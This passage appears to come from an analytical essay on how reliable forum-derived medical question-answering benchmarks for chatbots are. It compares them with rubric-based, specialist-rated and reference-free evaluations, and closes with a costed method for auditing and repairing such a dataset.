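Clinicians have checked the reference answers of some other medical tests. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) has 400 questions built from the hospital records of 43 patients. Software generated the reference answers from the notes, and a physician corrected 54 of them. Stinard, an emergency physician, then reviewed the references for 120 of the questions and recorded 241 judgements, usually two per question. Stinard rated the reference fully correct in 44% of these judgements, wrong in 29.5%, and in need of revision in 19.5%.

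Stinard was the only reviewer in that audit and had also designed the test and one of the systems it compared. But two outside physicians who reviewed 100 items were harsher, and found 61% to 64% of the references defective. Many errors occurred because the software took "history of heart failure" to mean that the heart failure had resolved, when doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition.

The audit shows how wrong references affected real scores, but the 44% isn't an estimate of r for a forum dataset because software produced these references. The model was right on 59% of the items with a wrong reference and 46% of those with a right one. It rarely shared the software's misreading, so s2 was low and the wrong references lowered its score. When the automatic scoring and Stinard disagreed, the scoring was too strict 97 times and too lenient 13 times.

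The wrong references also made the gap between the two systems Stinard compared look smaller. By Stinard's marking, the better system led by 35.0 percentage points on all the audited questions and by 41.4 points on those with a correct reference. The same system ranked first in both cases, as the formula predicts when neither system often repeats the references' errors.

Exam questions should have more reliable answers, since specialists write them and each has one intended option. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians independently answered each of 319 questions from MedQA, a set based on American licensing exams. They could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. They saw a long answer from GPT-4 but not the answer key. Individual clinicians agreed with the key on 51% to 59% of questions, and on 97 questions (30%) neither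 chose the key's answer.

This doesn't show that 30% of MedQA is wrong. Recchia and colleagues deliberately drew 80% of their sample from questions that GPT-4 had missed according to the key, which made both hard questions and faulty keys more common in the sample. Most of the clinicians had also trained in Britain, where practice sometimes differs. Recchia and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation applies to which question, and they excluded all 97 from their results.

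Expectations affected the clinicians too. One clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the key on 45.6% of the first 149. After Recchia and colleagues disclosed that the model did poorly on these questions according to the key, the same clinician agreed with the key on 57.6% of the rest.

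## Which conclusions about AI medical advice can these tests support?

In the 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, clinicians usually preferred GPT-3.5's answers to physicians' replies on r/AskDocs. Three years later, in ThReadMed-QA, Munnangi and Savage tested GPT-5, a far stronger model, on questions from the same forum and concluded that chatbots still fall short of physicians. The two studies used the physicians' replies differently. In the 2023 study, clinicians compared each reply with the chatbot's answer and could prefer either one. ThReadMed-QA used the physician's reply as the standard for judging the chatbot's answer, so a chatbot could at best match the physician.

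### The reply as contestant and as standard

GPT-5's mean score of 65 doesn't imply that a physician would have scored higher, because reference-based grading gives a model no credit for improving on the physician's answer. If a physician tells someone with a bumped head to watch for vomiting and confusion, and a model lists those symptoms plus seizures, the model can only tie with the physician. Clinicians comparing the two answers side by side could reward the model for the fuller list.

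A comparison has a different weakness because it depends on the raters noticing mistakes. In the toothpick case, all three clinicians preferred the chatbot's response even though it gave false assurance. A judge given the physician's more cautious reply might have taken off half a point for the false assurance.

The two findings are compatible, because clinicians may prefer a chatbot's answers overall even if most of those answers lack something the physician mentioned. The 2023 study supports the conclusion that clinicians tend to prefer a long chatbot response to a volunteer's short one. It doesn't show that chatbots beat physicians who can examine the patient. ThReadMed-QA supports the conclusion that five models often departed from what one physician wrote, but not that a second physician would have departed from it less.

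### Agreement and rankings

Reference-based grading measures agreement, so it best supports conclusions about how far a model agrees with physicians. Even these conclusions require a judge that clinicians have checked. They also need careful wording when a dataset has one reply per question, because the grading then measures agreement with whichever volunteer happened to answer.

A ranking of models can still be correct when some reference answers are wrong, if the gaps between scores are large enough. GPT-5 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 10.6 points on ThReadMed-QA. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the references were wrong, they could explain the whole lead only if GPT-5 scored 53 points higher than Haiku on those questions, which is implausible. But Haiku led GPT-4o by only 1 point, and a 5-point advantage on the questions with wrong references would explain that lead.

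The 95% confidence intervals for Haiku (52.3 to 56.6) and GPT-4o (51.7 to 55.2) overlap. These intervals account only for the uncertainty from sampling questions, so errors in the reference answers add more. The ranking also depends on what the reader cares about. Haiku gave more fully correct responses than GPT-4o but also more incorrect ones, so someone who mainly wants to avoid bad advice would rank GPT-4o higher.

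### Accuracy rates

Researchers can state how often a model's medical advice is accurate only if their references are correct and complete, or if they at least have a good estimate of how often the references aren't. No r/AskDocs dataset provides such references or such an estimate.

Munnangi and Savage nonetheless contrast GPT-5's 41% on ThReadMed-QA with its 90% on MedQA, a test based on licensing exams. They conclude that GPT-5's benchmark performance is "largely uninformative" about how it behaves with patients. But a model gets a MedQA question right by picking one of the listed options, whereas a fully correct response on ThReadMed-QA has to satisfy five conditions, most of which depend on one person's free-text reply. The stricter marking could explain much of the drop. The comparison therefore isn't good evidence that exam scores are a poor guide to real consultations, although Munnangi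 and Savage may well be right about that.

### Safety for patients

Safety is the hardest of these claims to support because it depends on what people tell the model and what they do after reading its response. A patient may never mention the symptom that matters, or may skip a warning in the fourth paragraph. Sambara and colleagues cite a randomised study by Bean and colleagues as evidence that imperfect interactions with users can strongly affect how well chatbots handle medical scenarios. A test that gives a model a finished post and grades the text of its response can't measure these effects.

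Such a test can show that a response contains a particular piece of dangerous advice or lacks a particular warning. Even then, the data may not support researchers' explanation of the results. For example, Munnangi and Savage report that 35% to 44% of the responses that followed a wrong response were also wrong, 1.9 to 6.1 times the error rate after a fully correct one. They describe this as a cascade, in which one error leads to the next.

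But some conversations may simply be harder than others, or involve a physician whose replies no model would match. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being marked wrong on each turn in half of the conversations, and a 5% chance in the other half. It would then be marked wrong 36% of the time after a response marked wrong, and 19% of the time after any other response, even though no error caused another.

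### MedRedFlag

Sambara and colleagues have made the strongest use of r/AskDocs replies so far, by testing one specific skill instead of overall accuracy. Patients often build a false assumption into their question, and a good physician may correct the assumption and decline to answer the question as asked, which Sambara and colleagues call redirection. In one example they made up to resemble real posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe. The toe is red, and she asks how best to remove what she thinks is a splinter. The researchers say that she needs to go to an emergency department and that instructions for removing a splinter could put her at risk.

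To find such cases, they had GPT-5 read the 33,090 question-answer pairs from MedRedQA that remained after their first filters. For each pair, it wrote one sentence stating what the patient had asked and another stating what question the physician seemed to answer. It flagged the pair only if all of these were true:

- the two questions differed
- the physician rejected or replaced the patient's premise
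- the reply didn't reasonably answer the original question.

Jokes, requests for more details and simple referrals to another provider didn't count. GPT-5 then listed the false assumptions that each physician had corrected. After removing pairs with missing context, the researchers had 1,103 questions containing 1,875 false assumptions.

A physician on the team checked 300 randomly chosen flagged pairs and found 7 errors (2.3%), in which the forum physician hadn't redirected the question or had relied on information missing from the dataset. The same physician also checked 60 pairs that GPT-5 hadn't flagged and found one missed redirection. At that rate, the roughly 31,700 unflagged pairs would contain about 530 missed redirections, so the pipeline may have missed around a third of the redirections in MedRedQA, although one case is too few for a reliable estimate. Missed cases matter little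 here, because a test is sound as long as the questions it includes are.

The researchers then put 100 of the questions to five models and had GPT-5 judge the responses on two measures. A response "addressed" the problem if it explicitly corrected at least one of the listed assumptions. It "accommodated" the problem if it still gave the patient what they had asked for. For the second measure, clinicians wrote a yes-or-no condition for each question, such as "Do they recommend methods to remove a splinter?" The clinicians could see the forum physicians' replies but defined the conditions independently of them.

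Two physicians on the team also labelled a sample of responses, with 110 labels for the first measure and 55 for the second. They agreed with the judge 93% of the time on both. Replacing the judge with Claude Opus 4.5 changed the results by less than 4 points on average, and the same models ranked best and worst.

| | Addressed a false assumption | Accommodated a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
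| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |

GPT-5 addressed the question's false assumption in 88% of its responses and answered the question anyway in 73%, so it must have done both in at least 61%. Physicians read ten of the responses that addressed a false assumption and found that three devoted 5% or less of their text to it.

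Telling the models which assumptions were false helped only partly. GPT-5 then addressed at least one of them in every response but still accommodated false assumptions in 60% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.5 addressed at least one in 99% of its responses and accommodated false assumptions in 33%.

### What MedRedFlag fixes and what it doesn't

This design avoids several weaknesses of forum replies. For the accommodation measure, the judge doesn't compare the response with the physician's reply, so it doesn't matter if that reply was short or omitted a warning sign. Clinicians wrote the conditions recently, so outdated advice matters less. The filters removed many of the questions that depended on a photo or a later comment. The researchers also checked their judge against physicians.

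But forum physicians still determine which questions are in the test and which assumptions count as false. Suppose a patient suspects that a new drug is causing their dizziness, and a physician on the forum wrongly says it isn't. The patient's suspicion could enter the dataset as a misconception, and a model that said the drug might be the cause would lose marks for failing to correct the patient.

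The check of 300 pairs wouldn't necessarily catch this, because it tested whether the physician had redirected the patient, not whether the physician was right to. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians' original replies may have been imperfect. The accommodation measure is less vulnerable to this problem, since a clinician reviewed each question before writing its condition. However, Sambara and colleagues provide these conditions only for the 100 test questions, so anyone who uses the other 1,003 has to rely on the assumptions that GPT-5 extracted from the forum replies.

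The test also has no human baseline, which the researchers list as future work. Every forum physician in the dataset redirected the patient, because the pipeline selected for that. Comparing GPT-5's 73% with 0% for physicians is therefore misleading, since other physicians would surely have answered some of these questions as asked. As with ThReadMed-QA, the design guarantees that the original physician does better than the model.

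An accommodating response isn't necessarily harmful either. A response that sends the woman with the red toe to an emergency department counts as accommodating if it also explains how to remove a splinter. When GPT-5 sorted the 100 test questions into overlapping categories, 81 involved correcting a premise and only 3 were emergencies.

The 73% also comes from an unusual kind of question, since the 1,103 pairs are about 3% of those GPT-5 processed. With only 100 test questions, the 13-point difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The results do support the conclusion that these five models often gave patients information that clinicians thought should be withheld.

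### Replies in the training data

Threads on r/AskDocs are public, and AI companies have also paid for access to Reddit. Google announced in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that it had access to Reddit's Data API, a structured feed of the site's content, and named training as one use. It said the deal didn't change its existing use of publicly available content, which also includes training.

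OpenAI (2024) announced that ChatGPT and new products would have access to the same feed, without mentioning training. But Reddit told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it would keep selling users' content to companies that want to train language models, according to 404 Media's *Reddit*. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected another $143.7 million from existing long-term contracts, mostly for content licensing, according to a note in its accounts, *3. Revenue* (2026).

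Reddit content may be getting harder for AI companies to access. Reddit announced no new licensing deals in its summer 2026 results (The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026). It also planned to start testing a login-only mode late that year, partly to stop AI companies from scraping its content (Vargas, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, 2026). Neither development does much to keep MedRedQA's threads out of training data, because even the newest had already been public for four years.

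None of this proves that a particular model was trained on a particular thread, and a model may not memorise a thread that appeared only once in its training data. But memorised replies can raise a score. Suppose a model's answers match the reference on 60% of unfamiliar questions, and it has memorised the replies to 10% of the test. If it repeats those replies, its score rises to 64%. If a fifth of the memorised replies are wrong, 2 of those 64 points come from repeating errors.

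Contamination therefore casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. Sambara and colleagues raise it as a reason to be careful about strong performance on MedRedFlag. Contamination doesn't explain the failures, because a model that had memorised the physicians' replies should have redirected more patients. The same applies to the low scores on ThReadMed-QA.

Rankings of models are more vulnerable to contamination, since one company may have trained its model on far more of the forum than another. Contamination was unlikely to matter in the 2023 study because the questions were only about two months old when the researchers gave them to ChatGPT, and the study had no reference answer for it to match.

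### Votes as a training signal

Reddit votes can also influence how a model writes. Developers commonly train chatbots using records of which of two responses people preferred. They train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 preferences, based on Reddit votes, between pairs of comments from 18 subreddits. Of these preferences, 7,219 come from r/AskDocs. The preferred comment in each pair got a higher score even though it wasn't posted first. Earlier comments get more exposure, so a later comment that scores higher presumably does so for some other reason.

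This removes one distortion in vote scores but not others. The researchers acknowledge that a high score can itself attract more upvotes and warn that the preferred response is "not necessarily the more factual one". Their selection rules don't mention verified flair, so a layperson's comment can count as better than a physician's. The researchers also started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and searched for similar ones, which probably favours popular topics.

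Researchers still use SHP. *VPO* (2024) describes a training method that calculates its targets directly from the vote scores, and *Pref-CTRL* (2026) uses 1,000 SHP examples for evaluation. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers trained models on SHP and scored them with a preference model called SteamSHP. The Stanford team had trained SteamSHP partly on SHP, so the same kind of votes influenced both the models and their scores.

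Something similar could happen in a medical test. If r/AskDocs readers upvote reassuring replies, a model trained on their votes will learn to reassure people. A test that uses upvoted replies as reference answers may then reward reassurance even when it isn't justified. The model might also have seen the reference answers during training, because SHP and MedRedQA both require comments to have a score of at least 2.

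For now, the effect is probably small. r/AskDocs accounts for only 1.9% of SHP, and voters in MedRedQA rarely had two physicians' replies to choose between. Developers also have reason to prefer other data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the training method, explains that preferences between responses from the model being trained, or a closely related one, work better than popular public datasets.

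But outsiders can't check, because the mix of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown. The Stanford researchers note that Anthropic has also reported using a different method to collect preferences from Reddit, but hasn't published the data.

### Forum posts and chatbot questions

People probably don't write to a chatbot the way they write to r/AskDocs. The forum's rules ask for a patient profile, and posters have to put everything in one message and wait for a stranger's reply. A chatbot user can type ten words, get an answer in seconds and add details later. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that the writing style likely differs, though they expect misconceptions and reluctance to seek in-person care to appear in both settings.

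The difference between forum posts and the questions people ordinarily ask AI could bias results either way. A full post with age, medication and history gives a model more information than a ten-word question, so a forum test may overstate how well the model would do in ordinary use. But MedRedQA and MedRedFlag allow only one response, so a model that sensibly asks how long a fever has lasted gets no reply and may lose marks for not giving advice.

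The datasets aren't typical of the forum either. Most posts never get a physician's reply, so they can't be used, and ThReadMed-QA's stricter rules leave only about one post in 740. MedRedQA also lacks posts with photos, even though people can now show many chatbots a photo of a rash.

For these reasons, we can't use a percentage from a forum dataset to estimate how often chatbots give their users bad advice. Individual failures in a test are better evidence of what happens in real use. If, in a test, GPT-5 explains splinter removal to a woman with diabetes and a red toe, it may well do the same for a real user who types the same question.

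## Do other references do better, and can a forum set be repaired?

Forum replies are free and answer questions that people actually asked. Most alternatives need a lot of physicians' time, and the cheap ones use text that wasn't written for a particular patient. References also differ in what counts as a correct answer, which determines the mistakes a test can detect.

### Lists of criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is probably the best-known alternative. A grader checks each response against a rubric instead of comparing it with one physician's reply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

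*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of these criteria. A response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. GPT-4.1 determines which criteria a response meets. The score is the response's total points divided by the most it could have earned.

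A rubric for the woman with the lisinopril cough could give points for naming the drug as the likely cause and for warning her about swollen lips. It could accept either Monday or within two weeks as the timing for an appointment. But what the rubric includes depends on who writes it, and a physician who forgets the swelling in a Reddit reply could also leave it out of a rubric.

Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. In September 2026 they searched Google for 3,611 of its questions and had GPT-4.1 grade the 3,474 usable Overviews. These earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and errors for only 11%, so the score does not mean that nearly half of what the Overviews said was wrong. They earned 21.6% for completeness.

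The rubrics also revealed errors that a general check missed. Among the Overviews that GPT-4.1 graded on whether they contained "no factually incorrect information", 93.4% passed. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named at least one specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and GPT-4.1 found such a claim in 22.2% of the Overviews. Even among those that had passed the general check, it found one in 28%. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have missed errors when the rubric didn't specify them. No clinician checked its judgments of the Overviews, so some of the 22.2% may have been flagged wrongly.

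A rubric can't penalise an error that its author didn't anticipate. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of HealthBench in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, noting that there are essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice. *GAPS* (2025) adds that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence, so a reader can't tell whether a criterion follows a guideline or one physician's habits.

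OpenAI's researchers also asked physicians to write their own answers to HealthBench conversations. Physicians working without AI scored lower than the models. When physicians could start from a model's response, they improved on those from models available in September 2024 but not on those from the April 2025 models. The low scores without AI suggest that a physician's unaided reply is a poor example of a complete answer. They are weak evidence of how well these physicians treat patients, because a rubric with 11 criteria favours long answers, which few physicians are used to writing.

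### Specialists rating possible actions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had specialists rate individual actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. They chose 100 cases in ten specialties from Stanford's electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician asks a question and a specialist answers after reading the patient's chart. They then had eight language models suggest both sensible and harmful actions a physician might take. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions.

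Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. Depending on the model, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions.

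Like the forum datasets, NOHARM started with answers that physicians had already written, but specialists then reviewed them. In 61% of cases, the reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details to the case. Some changes only added an acceptable alternative or removed a local custom, and the researchers had already altered the cases to protect privacy, so the 61% isn't an error rate. Still, if answers from specialists who could read the chart needed this much editing, free replies on Reddit probably need at least as much.

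Wu and colleagues also had 101 generalist physicians write plans for these cases. The physicians scored higher when they could use GPT-5.4, but still below leading models working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. Here too, a physician's own answer would have been a less complete reference than a list of actions that several specialists had checked.

NOHARM's questions come from physicians, which is its main limitation for judging advice to the public. Its automatic grader was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the response only implied it.

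### Answers written for the test

*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) resembles a forum dataset, but the physicians who wrote its answers had unlimited time. Its questions come from patients' conversations on K Health, an online clinical platform, and include only those that a physician could answer without knowing anything else about the patient. They average ten words. Six physicians answered 201 of them with access to medical references, and another physician reviewed the answers.

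Six other doctors split the answers into 1,589 statements. They labelled 892 as "must have", meaning crucial to tell the patient, and the rest as "nice to have". For instance, they split an answer about whether ringworm itches into four statements and labelled three "must have". The fourth was about ringworm but not about itching.

A model's comprehensiveness score is the share of must-have statements that its response includes. Contradictions of any statement are counted separately. Ordinary forum replies lack must-have labels, so graders have to judge for themselves which of the physician's remarks were essential.

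The work took about 450 hours and cost about $29,500, or roughly two and a quarter hours and $147 per answer. At that rate, replacing the 5,100 reference answers in MedRedQA's test set would take about 11,400 hours and cost about $750,000.

Even this method misses some errors. A false claim counts as a contradiction only if it conflicts with something the physician wrote, so a model isn't penalized for inventing a drug interaction that the answer never mentions. Essential statements are also hard to separate from optional ones. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a medical student and GPT-4o sorted 293 statements from another dataset into the same two categories. They agreed on 80.9%, with a kappa of only 0.554.

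### Text from health institutions

MedQuAD, a set of 16,412 question-answer pairs taken from US National Institutes of Health websites, needs no new work from physicians. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) used it instead of Reddit questions because forum posts lack clinically validated answers.

An institution has reviewed the text in MedQuAD, unlike a forum reply, but the text is too general to answer many questions about individual patients. It can list the side effects of lisinopril, but not whether a particular woman who has had a cough for two weeks should stop taking the drug. It can also be out of date, because MedQuAD dates from 2019 and its copy doesn't change when an institution updates its website.

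A trustworthy reference doesn't guarantee a useful score either. Buskila used BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, to compare five models' answers with MedQuAD's, and all five models scored within 0.005 of one another. An LLM judge using the same references gave the models average scores from 0.45 to 0.73.

### Review without a reference

Draelos and colleagues used no reference answers. They asked four chatbots 222 questions, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", and had physicians judge the 888 responses without knowing which chatbot had written each one. A response was acceptable if it was as good as what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. The share of problematic responses ranged from 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones ranged from 5% to 13%.

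The reviewers could object to anything, including mistakes nobody had anticipated. The most common problem was that a chatbot had failed to ask the patient something important. A reference answer that only gives advice can't show that a question was needed.

However, only one physician judged each response, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The verdicts also apply only to those responses, most of which the chatbots gave in late 2024. Testing a new model requires physicians to judge its responses too.

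Direct review by physicians may take less time than it sounds. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians took just under four minutes to rate a whole answer. At that speed, three physicians could rate a model's responses to all 201 K-QA questions in about 40 hours of combined work, so K-QA's 450 hours would cover about 11 models. Today's models often write longer responses than the ones in that study, which would make direct review slower. But a team that wants to test only two or three models probably doesn't need reference answers.

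| | What counts as correct | Physicians' work | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRedQA | The highest-scoring reply from a volunteer | None beyond the original reply | Anything the volunteer got wrong or left out |
| HealthBench | Criteria written for each conversation | 262 physicians, 48,562 criteria | Errors nobody anticipated |
| NOHARM | Specialists' ratings of possible actions | 29 physicians, 12,747 ratings | Actions not on the list |
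| K-QA | Must-have statements from a reviewed answer | About 450 hours for 201 answers | False claims about anything the answer doesn't cover |
| MedQuAD | Text from government health websites | None for the test | Whether the advice suits the patient |
| Draelos and colleagues | One physician's verdict on each response | 888 verdicts, and more for every new model | Whatever that physician overlooks |

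### How often physicians agree

If physicians disagree about what a good answer is, no reference can satisfy all of them. Bologna and colleagues measured physicians' agreement using 100 K-QA questions, each with the K-QA physician's answer and answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa, with ranges that reflect two ways of combining the sentence ratings.

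| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The physicians agreed well on whether a sentence was true, partly because almost every sentence was true and this version of kappa tends to be high when one verdict dominates. They agreed much less on whether an answer gave enough warning, which requires each rater to think of what is missing. This is a problem for forum datasets, because their replies seem to be incomplete more often than inaccurate.

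When physicians rated whole answers, K-QA's own answers scored only 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. Rated sentence by sentence, K-QA's answers scored 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters had marked answers down for being short. If so, the low quality ratings that clinicians gave r/AskDocs replies in the 2023 study may also overstate how many were wrong. However, an answer can mislead even if each sentence is true, and rating single sentences may not reveal that.

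*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases and in 25.8% of those where the criterion was about emergency referrals. ThReadMed-QA requires a model to match one physician's level of urgency, so the model may lose some marks on questions where a second physician would also have disagreed with the first.

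Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the variation in their verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This is mildly encouraging for anyone repairing a dataset, because an editor can clarify a vague question. But clarifying questions won't remove most disagreement, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. The analysis also covers only 34 criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations, not the thousands that were each written for a single conversation.

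Agreement looks much better in NOHARM, where the three raters' scores fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. But this definition of agreement is generous. It counts ratings of 7 and 9 as agreement, even though a 7 means that leaving out the action would do mild harm and a 9 means that it would do severe harm.

Comparing two answers can be harder than judging one. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024), pairs of doctors decided which of two models' answers was more correct, and could also choose a tie or neither. Across four batches of questions, they agreed 36% to 49% of the time, compared with the 25% to 42% expected by chance. Across correctness and the other criteria, the two doctors preferred opposite answers in only about 11% of their disagreements. Usually one chose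 a tie and the other chose a winner. The doctors were specialists in radiology and pathology, and family physicians might have agreed more about ordinary patients' questions.

### The dispute over HealthBench

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared general-purpose models with two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general-purpose models did better on questions from HealthBench and MedQA. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging serious flaws in the method and an undisclosed conflict of interest.

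OpenEvidence complained that HealthBench scores responses "largely based on arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices". For example, it said its tool had scored 20% worse on one question for not using a specific email header. It also said that other models had already seen the test questions and answers. The study's peer reviewers had raised a related concern. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes the published review history, in which they saw "an unavoidable epistemic circularity" because the same institutions and methods had shaped the test, its scoring and the models.

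The researchers had added 100 questions from real clinicians in response to the reviewers, and physicians judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models did better again. Two outside researchers, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found this the most compelling part of the study, though Ghassemi said an overall ranking would favour models that write fluently. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce the study and that it lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. Oermann said the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. A later study found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

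The complaint about style is partly fair. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the statements in HealthBench's shared criteria, and the models labelled about 70% as normative, meaning judgments about what a good response should do. But a normative criterion needn't be about style, since whether a response should send someone to hospital is also a judgment.

HealthBench also labels its criteria by type, so researchers can leave out the ones about communication. Google's Overviews scored 38.2% on all criteria and 39.3% on accuracy and completeness alone, so the other criteria hardly affected their overall score. Publishing both figures for OpenEvidence would show how much it lost for style.

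The circularity is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI designed HealthBench and the test's standard grader is an OpenAI model. Bias toward OpenAI can't fully explain the specialised tools' lower scores, since Google's and Anthropic's models also beat them, but all three companies could have trained on the public questions.

How a rubric divides its points also affects scores. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied HealthBench Professional, a later test built on clinicians' conversations. Some of its criteria bundle several requirements, such as those that give full points for "at least one of the following". When Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria and regraded the same responses, the six models' scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

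### Repairing a forum dataset

The physicians in these studies agreed most on narrow questions, such as whether a sentence is true. A team repairing a dataset like MedRedQA could use narrow questions too.

1. **Remove what nobody can repair.** Questions that depend on a photo or a later comment should go first, as they did when Sambara and colleagues built MedRedFlag.
2. **Draw 200 question-reply pairs at random.** Popular or disputed replies would give an error rate only for popular or disputed replies.
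3. **Hide usernames, flair and vote scores from the reviewers.** The scores belong in a separate file, because comparing them with the verdicts later would show whether votes favour accurate replies.
4. **Have two specialists in the relevant field judge each pair independently.** Before they see the reply, they should write down what a good answer must include, so that the reply doesn't shape their expectations. They then check whether anything in it is false, whether anything essential is missing, and whether it matches current guidelines. They should record which guideline they used and its date.
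5. **Have a third specialist settle disagreements.** The team should also publish how often the first two disagreed.
6. **Rewrite or drop the replies that fail.** Rewriting is better where possible, because dropping them may remove the hardest questions and make every model look good. A reply that only asks how long a fever has lasted may have to go.
7. **Publish the error rate.** False, incomplete and outdated replies need separate counts because they affect a model's score differently.

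If two specialists each spent 15 minutes per reply, 200 replies would take them a combined 100 hours. Those 15 minutes are nearly four times what Bologna and colleagues' physicians needed to rate an answer. At the hourly rate implied by K-QA's budget, the work would cost about $6,600, though specialists might well charge more.

This would give an error rate for the whole dataset but repair only 200 replies. To produce a clean test of 1,000 questions, the specialists would have to check all 1,000. If 15% failed and each rewrite took as long as a K-QA answer, the work would take about 840 hours and cost about $55,000, plus the third specialist's time. Writing 1,000 new answers the K-QA way would take about 2,240 hours and cost $147,000. Repair is therefore cheaper unless a much larger share of the replies fails.

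### Using the error rate

Suppose the specialists find defects in 30 of the 200 replies. The estimated defect rate is 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 10.7% to 20.6%. If they checked 800 replies and found defects in 120, the interval would narrow to between 12.7% and 17.6%.

Now suppose a model scores 0.70 on the unrepaired dataset. If it never repeats an error in a reference and is equally accurate on every kind of question, its true accuracy is its score divided by the share of sound references:

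0.70 ÷ 0.85 = 0.82

Dividing the model's score of 0.70 by the two ends of the interval, 0.893 and 0.794, would put its accuracy between about 78% and 88%. This correction can't change a ranking, since it divides every model's score by the same number.

The assumptions will often be wrong, and in these examples that makes the model less accurate than the correction suggests.

| What happens on the defective 15% | True accuracy of a model that scores 0.70 |
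|---|---|
| The model never repeats an error and is as accurate as elsewhere | 82% |
| It repeats a fifth of the errors but is as accurate as elsewhere | 79% |
| It never repeats an error but is right on only half of these questions | 78% |

A model will repeat errors in the replies if it has memorised the replies or learned the same outdated advice. It will be less accurate on these questions if they are unusually hard, which is plausible because questions that physicians got wrong may also be hard for a model. Without assumptions about the model, a defect rate of exactly 15% means only that its accuracy is between 55% and 85%.

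The correction also assumes that every defective reply is a false answer that a correct response would contradict. If only 13 of the 30 replies were false or outdated and the other 17 were incomplete, the right divisor would be 0.935 and the estimate would fall to 75%. Incomplete replies can even inflate a score, because an AI response that leaves out the same information can still be marked correct.

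The interval covers only the sampling error from choosing 200 replies. It doesn't cover differences between reviewers, which can be large, as in the Hannover study, or mistakes by the LLM judge.

The team could test one of the assumptions by running the model on the 30 questions with defective replies and having the specialists count how often it repeats the physician's error. If the model repeated the error on 3 of them, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 26%. A reliable figure would require many more defective replies than a sample of 200 is likely to contain.
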